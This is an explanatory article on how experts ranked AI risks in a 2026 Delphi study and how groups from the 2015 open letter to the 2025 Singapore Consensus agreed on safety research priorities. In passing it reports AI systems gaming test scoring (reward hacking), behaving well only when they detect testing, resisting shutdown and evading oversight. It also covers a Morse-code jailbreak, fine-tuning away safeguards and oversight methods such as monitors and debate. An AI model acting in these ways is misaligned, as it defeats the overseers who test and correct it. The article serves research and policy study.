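# Agreeing on AI safety research priorities instead of ranking AI risks

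## What is the difference between ranking AI risks and agreeing on research priorities?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the recent work concerns general-purpose AI, which means systems that can do a wide range of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do them, such as today's chatbots and software agents. One such system can draft a letter, look for flaws in a bank's software and keep a lonely teenager company, so it might cause many kinds of harm. These include fraud, discrimination, lost jobs, AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it.

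Governments, companies and research funders cannot give every AI risk equal attention. Some experts have tried to help them choose by ranking the risks, which means ordering hazards by how likely and how severe people judge the harm from each to be. Other experts have tried to agree on research priorities, which are lines of research that a group says deserve more effort or money. A list of research priorities need not be in any order.

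Ranking AI risks and agreeing on research priorities call for different judgments. To rank cyberattacks above job losses, a panel has to decide how likely each is and how many lost jobs are as bad as one crippled hospital network. If the panel instead recommends better tests of what hackers can do with an AI model, it has to decide that the answer is worth knowing and that researchers could find it. Someone who thinks the cyber threat is overblown and someone who thinks it is dire could both want those tests.

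*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a prominent attempt to agree on research priorities. It came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants in Singapore and has since had a second edition. The fullest recent example of ranking AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), which reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk.

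### Likelihood, severity and the Delphi method

Risk managers usually describe a hazard by its likelihood, which is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period, and its severity, which is how bad the harm would be. Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, organizations weight the severity of each risk by its likelihood and spend their effort in proportion. A 50% chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $500,000. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million, so it ranks higher. But if the true chance of the billion-dollar loss is 0.01%, its expected cost drops to $100,000 and the order reverses.

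Insurers can estimate how likely house fires are by counting past fires, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. A ranking that includes AI catastrophes has to rest on expert judgment, and the order can depend on disagreements about very small probabilities.

A Delphi study collects expert judgment through a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group by reputation. Sharing reasons clears up disagreements that arose only because people read a question differently. Disagreement that remains after several rounds is more likely to reflect a real difference of opinion.

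### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited people from 37 countries who had at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications on AI risk. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities, and nine people worked at companies that build the most advanced models. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

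The 24 hazards came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a categorized inventory of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated severity only for hazards they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each hazard, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic), according to how likely each level seemed in the five years to late 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or non-monetary damage on a civilizational scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Severe harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and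 companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the average expert estimate put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 hazards. These five had the highest average severity:

| Hazard | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
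|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI systems able to deceive, hack or help design weapons) | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI to do mass harm) | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Power centralization (AI concentrating wealth and control in few hands) | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 |
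| False information (AI systems spreading errors that people act on) | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 |

The intervals matter more than the order of the rows. Saeri and colleagues computed them by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing survey answers and measures how much the average varies. Each interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these. It does not bound the true chance of a catastrophe, because the whole panel could be wrong in the same direction.

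The interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the interval for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. Because the two overlap, the published figures give no firm ground for placing one hazard above the other. The overlap does not prove that experts see them as equally likely to end in catastrophe, since a proper test would look at the difference between the two averages. The half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is even weaker ground for a ranking. Even the interval for false information, at the bottom of the table, overlaps with the one at the top. The study supports the claim that experts see a group of leading hazards, but it offers little support for an order within the group.

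The order also changes with the measure. Mean severity is the average of the severity levels, numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), weighted by the probability the expert gave each one. An expert who is certain of substantial harm therefore gets the same score, 3, as one who sees an even chance of negligible harm and catastrophe. The average also treats all steps between levels as equal, although each stands for roughly a hundredfold increase in financial loss. This is how competitive dynamics can tie for first place on mean severity but come fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe. Readers can compare the rankings under each measure on the project's results page, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*.

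The same survey produced two other rankings. When all the experts picked the three hazards that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list and twentieth by severity. In the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Environmental harm, which is not in the table above, had a 12% chance, the same as dangerous capabilities and weapons.

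That last result comes from the smallest panel in the study, 34 people who named environmental harm as their field. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own subject, so comparing two hazards partly means comparing two groups of specialists. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. The percentages are therefore best read as a record of what this panel believed.

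### What the rounds changed

The paper does not report how far the average ratings moved between rounds or break the ratings down by discipline, so it cannot show whether discussion brought, for example, computer scientists and lawyers closer together. The experts' written comments show that some individuals changed their minds. One raised their rating for competitive dynamics after reading the others' reasons, arguing that many severe scenarios begin with developers cutting corners to keep up. Another moved schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents. Some experts did not change their minds. Most of the panel gave governments and regulators high responsibility for dealing with AI risks, but one expert kept rating them "minimally responsible" for fraud and compared the majority view to blaming judges for crime.

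Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on who is vulnerable and who is responsible as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median. They set no such threshold for severity and instead published averages and distributions. They report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for hazards with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The severity ranking therefore averages opinions that were still far apart after three rounds.

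### Present harms and future systems

Some of that distance follows an older split in the field. Researchers in AI ethics mostly start with harms that existing systems already cause, such as a hiring tool that turns away qualified women. Researchers in AI safety, in the narrower sense, more often start with what future, more capable systems might do. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the safety tradition to writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned of machines more intelligent than people, and the ethics tradition to critical theory and social studies of science. They report that critics of the safety tradition think a focus on improbable disasters takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now, while critics of the ethics tradition say engineers have difficulty turning calls for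 justice into changes in a model.

The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 were within one group. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to classify about 3,500 papers and found that 95.4% did not engage in any depth with the other field. However, researchers have little reason to discuss the other field in a paper on a narrow technical problem, so the figure reflects work habits more than hostility. Individual researchers also work in both fields more often than the collaboration data suggest. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's data, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields.

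A ranking is awkward for these researchers because it requires them to place both kinds of harm on one scale. The scale in the Delphi study equated a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion and with the global collapse of democracy, so a wave of fraud can receive the same score as an engineered pandemic. Some experts found that familiar harms could reach the top level through financial losses. One pointed out that $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and argued that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. Another calculated that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would count as a catastrophe, even in a future that went well for almost everyone.

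The scale also had no category for harm to AI systems themselves, which a minority of researchers take seriously. One expert saw a more than 99.999% chance that AI welfare would turn out not to be a problem, but added that otherwise the suffering could be many times that of all factory farming. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts because the experts had interpreted the question in different ways.

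People disagree about what counts as a "catastrophe." *Whose Safety?* (2026) reviews 2,182 AI safety papers, none of which named Black communities as the people harmed. It argues that researchers classify well-documented harms to Black people in health care and hiring as "bias" because of who suffers them, regardless of severity. Only 28 of the papers (1.3%) dealt with catastrophic risk, which complicates the usual picture of the safety field as focused on catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that defining the field as the prevention of future catastrophes denies priority to work on present harms before anyone has compared the two.

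The evidence for different risks is as hard to compare as the harms. Researchers can study discrimination in hiring by examining decisions that employers have already made, but for loss of control they rely on laboratory experiments and theoretical arguments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of behavior that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception, and graded the overall evidence "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. No study scored highly for how closely it resembled real-world use, and researchers may never be able to responsibly test the most dangerous behavior under realistic conditions.

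Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should not hold every kind of risk to one standard of evidence, because doing so makes risks with complicated causes look weaker than they are. They add that loss of control should not draw resources away from risks with firmer evidence. A skeptic could answer that a lower standard for speculative risks lets almost any frightening story onto the list. Anyone who ranks risks has to decide whether to use one standard for all of them, either openly or through the design of the questionnaire.

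Agreeing on a ranking of AI risks over the next five years is also hard because it requires forecasts, and people disagree most about forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used AI models to analyze arguments about AI made by guests on a popular technology podcast. Guests who disagreed about whether AI threatens human survival rarely disputed current facts. They differed over forecasts and over what causes what. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but the finding fits the Delphi results.

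### From a hazard to a research project

Even if everyone accepted a ranking of AI risks, it would not determine what to study. Saeri and colleagues asked how bad each hazard was and who should deal with it, but not how easily it could be reduced. They note that a grave risk with no known remedy may call for restrictions on the use of AI, while a moderate risk with a cheap remedy may deserve attention first. Setting a research agenda requires at least a rough idea of how easily each risk could be reduced, and a view on whether a lack of knowledge is the obstacle.

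Power centralization ranked near the top on every measure described above, but Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards in a model cannot resolve it, and they assign it to competition policy, labor protections and other forms of governance. A list of research priorities confined to technical AI safety, meaning research on making AI systems trustworthy and on testing and monitoring them, could leave out much of this problem, but that would not mean the problem is minor.

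The reverse happens with interpretability, the effort to understand how an AI model arrives at its output. One Delphi expert saw little societal harm in a lack of transparency itself, because the damage would be counted under other risks. Another put it among the top three concerns, arguing that without interpretability nobody can tell whether a model is lying. A lack of transparency is therefore hard to rank as a hazard, but interpretability research has support from both ethics and safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers study explanations so that people can understand the decisions made about them, while safety researchers study the inner workings of models to monitor and control them.

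Some of the same people have worked on both risk rankings and research agendas. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, co-authored the Delphi study, coordinated the writing of the 2025 Singapore Consensus with four others, and is one of three lead writers of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, also contributed to the Delphi study and to both editions of the Consensus. The Delphi survey took place after the first Singapore meeting, in April 2025, and before the second, in May 2026.

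## What agreements on AI safety research came before Singapore?

Well before the Singapore meetings, AI researchers who disagreed about the danger supported the same research. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's members were mostly skeptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves. But they thought more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex computer systems would be valuable. They also recommended research on the intelligence explosion, starting with a better definition of it.

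### The 2015 open letter

The panel's two chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, later signed an open letter with a much larger group. The letter grew out of a private conference of AI researchers and experts in law, economics and risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized the conference and shared the cost with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). Attendees commented on a draft list of research topics, and the institute opened the short letter for signature. More than 70 people had signed by January 11, 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The total has since passed 11,000.

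*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 letter from the Future of Life Institute, endorsed research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as important and timely, and said it could start right away. Its signatories agreed on very little about risk. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming any or estimating how likely a disaster is. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, could therefore sign the same text as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded an institute to study the dangers of superintelligent machines.

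A longer paper with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first published in AI Magazine in 2015), listed the topics and divided them into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities range from unemployment and the law on self-driving cars to proofs that software works as intended. The long-term priorities concern systems that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues acknowledged that researchers' estimates of the chance of building such systems "vary widely", but argued that the chance only had to be non-negligible to justify a modest investment, which they compared to home insurance.

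The comparison also shows that people who disagree about a risk may agree to a small expense but not a large one. On expected cost alone, the owner of a $300,000 house should pay a $300 premium if the yearly chance of losing it is above 0.1%. At a premium of $30,000, the chance would have to be above 10%. Two owners who put it at 0.5% and 20% would both buy the $300 policy, but only the second would buy the $30,000 one. The letter asked for "expanded research" and named no sum, so its signatories never had to find out at what amount they would disagree.

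### Future dangers as ordinary accidents

A year later, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley avoided the dispute in a different way. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative and imprecise, and that accidents could be discussed without it. They defined an accident as a case in which designers had a certain task in mind but the system they built produced harmful and unexpected results. Two of the six, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had signed the 2015 letter, but the paper needed agreement only from its co-authors.

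Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn which stray objects to throw away, although it can only occasionally ask people.
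- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping strategies and must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

A student could work on these problems with the methods of the day. An obvious way to limit side effects is to penalize the robot in proportion to how much the room differs from its initial state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such a robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still can be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Readers who worry about superintelligence can see this as a small version of a grave problem, and other readers can see it as advice on building a better robot.

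This approach also narrowed the subject. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but left it out of their paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems with real cases to look for what the framing misses. One limit comes from the definition of an accident, which measures harm against what the designer intended. If a company knows that its hiring tool turns away qualified women and sells it anyway, the harm does not count as an accident because the designer expected it.

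### The 2023 Singapore questions

The first Singapore Conference on AI, in December 2023, brought back many of the excluded subjects. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Our brain trust of AI Experts* lists Tallinn, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the philosopher Seth Lazar and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic among the 42 delegates. Some delegates saw AI mainly as an opportunity. Others focused on risk, some on social harms and some on a threat to human existence. The organizers wanted the group to identify the important issues before anyone proposed solutions, so they asked the delegates to write questions.

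Over three days, the delegates used discussion and indicative votes to cut 170 questions to 12, according to *SCAI* (2024) by the Topos Institute, which designed the event with Singapore's government. For each question, they wrote down the exact wording, their assumptions and some signs of progress. The final questions, listed in the Singapore Conference on AI's *List of SCAI Questions* (2023), cover education, scientific discovery and disinformation, as well as the reliability of AI systems and methods for evaluating their safety.

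The votes did not produce a ranking. In the foreword to *The SCAI Questions* (2023), the organizers explained that the numbering is for reference only and that the questions do not necessarily represent any participant's views. Being listed as a participant is therefore a weaker commitment than signing, since a delegate could lose every vote and still be listed.

*SCAI Question 9* asks how to mitigate both catastrophic risks and ongoing harms, "recognising that there are diverse opinions" on their severity, probability, urgency and reversibility. The delegates added that answering it would require a way to decide which risks are catastrophic and deserve more attention, so ranking risks, which they had avoided, became a research task. They also expected the disagreement to increase costs, since preparing for several kinds of catastrophe takes more people and resources than preparing for one.

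### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Two months earlier, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang had brought together scientists from China and the West at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). This group started from agreement about the danger. In a statement that appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the 19 signatories declared that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version has "will" instead of "may".

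The signatories wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit research in at least the same proportion. They also called for mandatory registration of powerful models and the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses certain "red lines".

At the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It ruled out AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of this. Participants also repeated the call to spend a third of budgets on safety and asked for research on how to test whether a system is close to a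 red line. In Venice that September, they asked states to cooperate on safety research separately from their competition over AI capabilities. They also proposed international funds for methods that would let one state check another's claims about its AI systems (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024).

The Dialogues therefore set aside the rivalry between states. The signatories already agreed that AI could be catastrophic, so their statements are good evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can agree, but not that people worried about AI can agree with skeptics. The series has continued since the 2025 Singapore meeting. Tsinghua University reports in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) that participants at the fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.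 They warned that groups with little technical skill would have some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

Five of the eight experts on the committee that planned the 2025 Singapore Consensus had signed the Ditchley Park statement, but the document they helped draft has more in common with the 2015 paper.

### Which priorities lasted ten years

| 2015 paper | 2025 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|
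| Verification ("Did I build the system right?") | Kept, with the same question |
| Validity ("Did I build the right system?") | Kept as "specification and validation" |
| Security | No main heading; spread over system development and secure testing |
| Control | Kept, and extended to monitoring AI across society |
| Economic impact | Measuring effects on work and inequality stays; research on economic policy goes |
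| Law and ethics | Mostly gone, apart from research on making AI follow laws and ethical principles |
| No heading | Risk assessment, including tests for dangerous capabilities and the study of loss of control |

The biggest addition is risk assessment. Russell and colleagues had few general-purpose systems to test in 2015, whereas by 2025 developers had promised to base model release decisions on test results. The division into short-term and long-term priorities has disappeared. In 2015 verification, validity, security and control each appeared twice, once for existing systems and once for hypothetical ones.

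Reward hacking shows why the division became hard to maintain. The 2015 paper borrows a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that, when told to collect as much dirt as possible, keeps dumping its dirt and collecting it again. The 2016 example of a robot that switches off its vision was also hypothetical. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* could cite a real AI system that found flaws in the scoring of its programming work and passed tests without solving the problems.

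Some of the continuity comes from the same people being involved. Russell and Tegmark wrote the 2015 paper with Daniel Dewey and sat on the 2025 planning committee, and Tegmark also helped coordinate the writing. Bengio, Steinhardt and Richard Mallah signed in 2015 and contributed again in 2025. The surviving headings therefore show that one circle of researchers kept its priorities and persuaded a larger group to accept them. They would be stronger evidence if a separate group had arrived at the same list.

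### What the signatories said later

Signatories of the 2015 letter still disagreed about the danger. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, a signatory who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. Russell, who had also signed, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". But Etzioni and Russell both wanted safe machines. The 2015 paper and the 2025 Consensus each quote a line that Etzioni wrote with Daniel Weld in the 1990s, warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone can make them credibly safe.

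The signatories' views later moved further apart. LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, all signed in 2015. When the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun in October 2024 whether AI would soon be powerful enough to endanger people, he called the idea "complete B.S." Hinton had by then signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to the participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another 2015 signatory, went further than either statement in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

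Hinton changed his mind, but there is little sign that the letter influenced him. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did because he had seen how fast the technology was improving. Nobody surveyed the signatories before and after they signed, so a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. A large convergence in their views would be hard to reconcile with their public statements.

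The 2025 Consensus does not report one either. It repeats the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible while others consider it likely. That report is a government-backed review of the evidence chaired by Bengio.

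## How was the 2025 Singapore Consensus reached, and what does it say?

The Singapore Consensus came out of a one-day meeting on April 26, 2025. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecommunications, organized the meeting. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*, the participants met to "articulate and set priorities" for making AI reliable, secure and safe.

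### From draft to publication

An eight-member planning committee shaped the program. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, named its members in her *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025): the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Luke Ong, Tegan Maharaj and Ya-Qin Zhang, the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy scholar Xue Lan.

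The text started as a consultation draft that drew on the International AI Safety Report, which 33 governments backed, and on about a dozen earlier research agendas. The reference list includes agendas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, along with the 2015 paper by Russell and colleagues. A hundred people could hardly have written a long technical document from scratch in a day, but starting from a draft favors the topics already in it. Those topics stay unless someone objects, whereas someone has to propose a missing topic and persuade the others to add it.

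More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) allotted 90 minutes each to developing safe systems and assessing risks, and an hour each to controlling systems after release and small-group discussions. If 100 people had shared a 90-minute session equally, each would have had 54 seconds to speak, so participants' written comments probably shaped the details of the text more than anything said in the room. After further revision, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* appeared on May 8, twelve days after the meeting.

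The published text describes no vote or minimum level of support for including a topic, and it records no dissent. By contrast, the first Singapore conference held indicative votes, and the Delphi study used a 90% test for consensus. A topic may have stayed in because nearly everyone thought it important, or because nobody minded it enough to argue. Joint documents are often written this way, but readers can't tell whether 95 contributors or 40 would fund a particular line of research.

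Contributors took part as individuals, so being listed does not commit their employers, such as OpenAI or a government, to anything.

### What the contributors agreed to study

The Singapore Consensus sorts technical AI safety research into three areas: risk assessment, development and control. It follows the engineering idea of defense in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. Risk assessment means finding out what harm a system could do, development means building systems that behave as intended, and control means monitoring them after release and stepping in when something goes wrong.

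One research problem in risk assessment is how to run good uplift studies. In these studies, researchers give one group of people access to an AI system, withhold it from another, and compare how well the groups do at a task. If 10% of novices can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure without the system and 25% can with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Some AI companies have run such studies on planning biological attacks. The contributors also wanted field tests of effects on users' mental health, starting with small, controlled trials and expanding gradually, as drug trials do.

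Measurement is another problem. A model can do well on a test because it is good at tests, so its score may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use. Some tests are supposed to measure something abstract, such as deception, and it is hard to show that they do. Measurement error has practical consequences once a developer adopts a risk threshold, a level of risk at which it must act. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 20 points. If the test can be off by 10 points in either direction, a careful developer has to act once the result reaches 10. If the test is accurate to within 2 points, the developer can wait until 18. Better measurement therefore appeals to companies that want fewer unnecessary restrictions as well as to people who worry about missing a danger.

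Even a precise test covers only the behavior that someone thought to look for. The Singapore Consensus cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release. Outside evaluators might catch more of these failures, but companies do not want to hand over their models. The Consensus therefore calls for testing arrangements that prevent the evaluator from copying the model and the developer from seeing the exact tests. Researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires.

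The development area begins with deciding what a system should do. A chatbot that learns from users' approval may learn to flatter them, since people tend to approve of their own opinions. The problem gets harder when users disagree. The Singapore Consensus calls this "fundamentally unsolvable" and proposes research on procedures that people might accept anyway, such as forms of voting.

Much of the development area concerns making good behavior last. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone can download them and train the models further. Often a few dozen steps of training on harmful material can remove the safeguards. The contributors suggested looking for sturdier safeguards in the original training, for example by choosing the training data more carefully or teaching the model harmless falsehoods about dangerous subjects.

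A different approach is to build useful systems that lack at least one of three properties, namely autonomy, generality and intelligence. The Singapore Consensus describes systems with all three as the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has no autonomy. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence.

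Work on systems with mathematical guarantees of safety is more ambitious still. One method would convert part of what a model has learned into ordinary computer code and then prove that the code meets its specification. The contributors acknowledged that nobody could yet give strong assurances of this kind about the most advanced systems. Three of the eight planners, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, had co-written a 2024 paper promoting this approach, so they had a stake in its inclusion. Without a record of the votes or objections, readers cannot tell from the text how much support the approach had outside their circle.

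Some problems in the control area resemble ordinary security work. Companies can monitor users for signs of misuse, but most users are harmless. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning serious harm. A monitor that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would also flag about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged users would be dangerous. Some of the innocent people would be researchers testing the system for weaknesses. The contributors therefore asked for monitors with few false alarms as well as monitors that catch more misuse.

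An AI system can be hard to shut off safely. Shutting down the system that drives a car is unsafe unless another system can take over the steering, and a program running on many computers may have no single switch. A more capable AI system might also try to prevent the shutdown. The Singapore Consensus proposes research on scalable oversight for such systems, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In one version, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. The Singapore Consensus warns that such methods might fail with systems far more capable than people.

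The control area also extends beyond the individual company. The contributors recommended research on ways to trace AI-generated images, verify the identity of AI agents on websites and record serious incidents. They compared shared incident records to the accident data that competing aircraft makers exchange, and called such records an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors benefit from sharing them and give up little advantage by doing so.

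### Definitions for one document

Researchers define some of the terms used in these topics differently. The Singapore Consensus defines them for its own purposes, and its definitions are not meant as a standard for the field.

Alignment is often defined as making an AI system's goals, values and behavior match what its makers intended. But researchers do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any. The 2025 Consensus therefore uses a narrower working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which it says reflects most current research. Researchers can use this definition whether they think talk of machine goals is confused or fear that a model is hiding its goals.

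They might still disagree about whether the research had succeeded. If a model behaved well in every test only because it detected that it was being tested, the first researcher might call it aligned on the available evidence, while the second would want to know why it behaved well. The second researcher's question falls under the study of goals in AI systems, which the document lists as a research topic. Researchers can agree to include that topic without first agreeing on the answer.

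The Singapore Consensus treats honesty similarly. Researchers can sometimes identify what a model internally represents as true, and can then call the model dishonest if it states the opposite. When they cannot, the paper calls honesty "operationally undefined". To adopt one definition for the whole field, the contributors would first have had to settle how often researchers can identify what a model represents as true, which is a subject of the research they were recommending.

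### How the text handles loss of control

The biggest disagreement concerns loss of control. The Singapore Consensus describes two ways this could happen: people could gradually hand control to AI systems, or the systems could actively undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals. Drawing on the International AI Safety Report, it says experts broadly agreed that general-purpose AI in early 2025 lacked the capabilities for either, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

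The contributors wrote that the range of opinion about the size of the risk showed a need for better methods of assessing it, which would bring "more evidence and consensus". They did not try to average these views or choose among them.

To make loss of control easier to study, the Singapore Consensus separates what AI systems can do from what they tend to do. Researchers can test whether a model can evade oversight, then study how often it does so when it has the chance. They can also estimate how well a control method would work. The document's example comes from an MIT group, including Tegmark, that studied chains of supervision in which each AI system oversees a slightly more capable one. Suppose a chain has three links, each link holds with a probability of 90%, and failures are independent. The whole chain then holds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. People who disagree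 about loss of control could at least argue about whether 90% is right, and whether one clever model might break all three links in the same way.

This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it is not neutral. Someone who considers loss of control implausible may also consider research on it a poor use of money, but the topic is still on the list. To illustrate the range of opinion, the passage cites only a statement in which AI executives and researchers called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and it quotes no skeptic by name. The passage does not say what result would justify giving the topic less attention, so it is easier to see how new evidence could strengthen the case for this research than weaken it.

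The Singapore Consensus declines to rank risks but recommends research on tools for ranking them, much as the delegates did in 2023. It warns that acting early on an emerging risk may prove unnecessary, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. To address this "evidence dilemma", it recommends adapting forecasting methods from fields such as nuclear safety, including the Delphi study.

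### Priorities without an order

The Singapore Consensus lists research topics without ranking or scoring them, even though its title includes the word "priorities" and the organizers intended to identify and prioritize research areas. It also does not recommend how to divide a budget among the topics.

The sections are not numbered in order of importance either. Risk assessment comes first in the body, but development comes first in the abstract, as it did at the meeting. The study of loss of control is the last of the seven topics within risk assessment, after field tests of harms such as deepfakes and lost privacy, but this does not mean the contributors considered it the least important. They also gave the control of highly capable systems its own section.

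Most entries describe a problem and the limits of current methods, then suggest "frontiers" for future work. Words such as "key" appear so often that they do little to distinguish one topic from another. A foundation that can afford only one project would find good reasons in the list to fund either better watermarks on AI-generated images or mathematical proofs of safety, but no way to choose between them. The watermarks might bring a modest benefit soon, while the proofs might take many years and fail.

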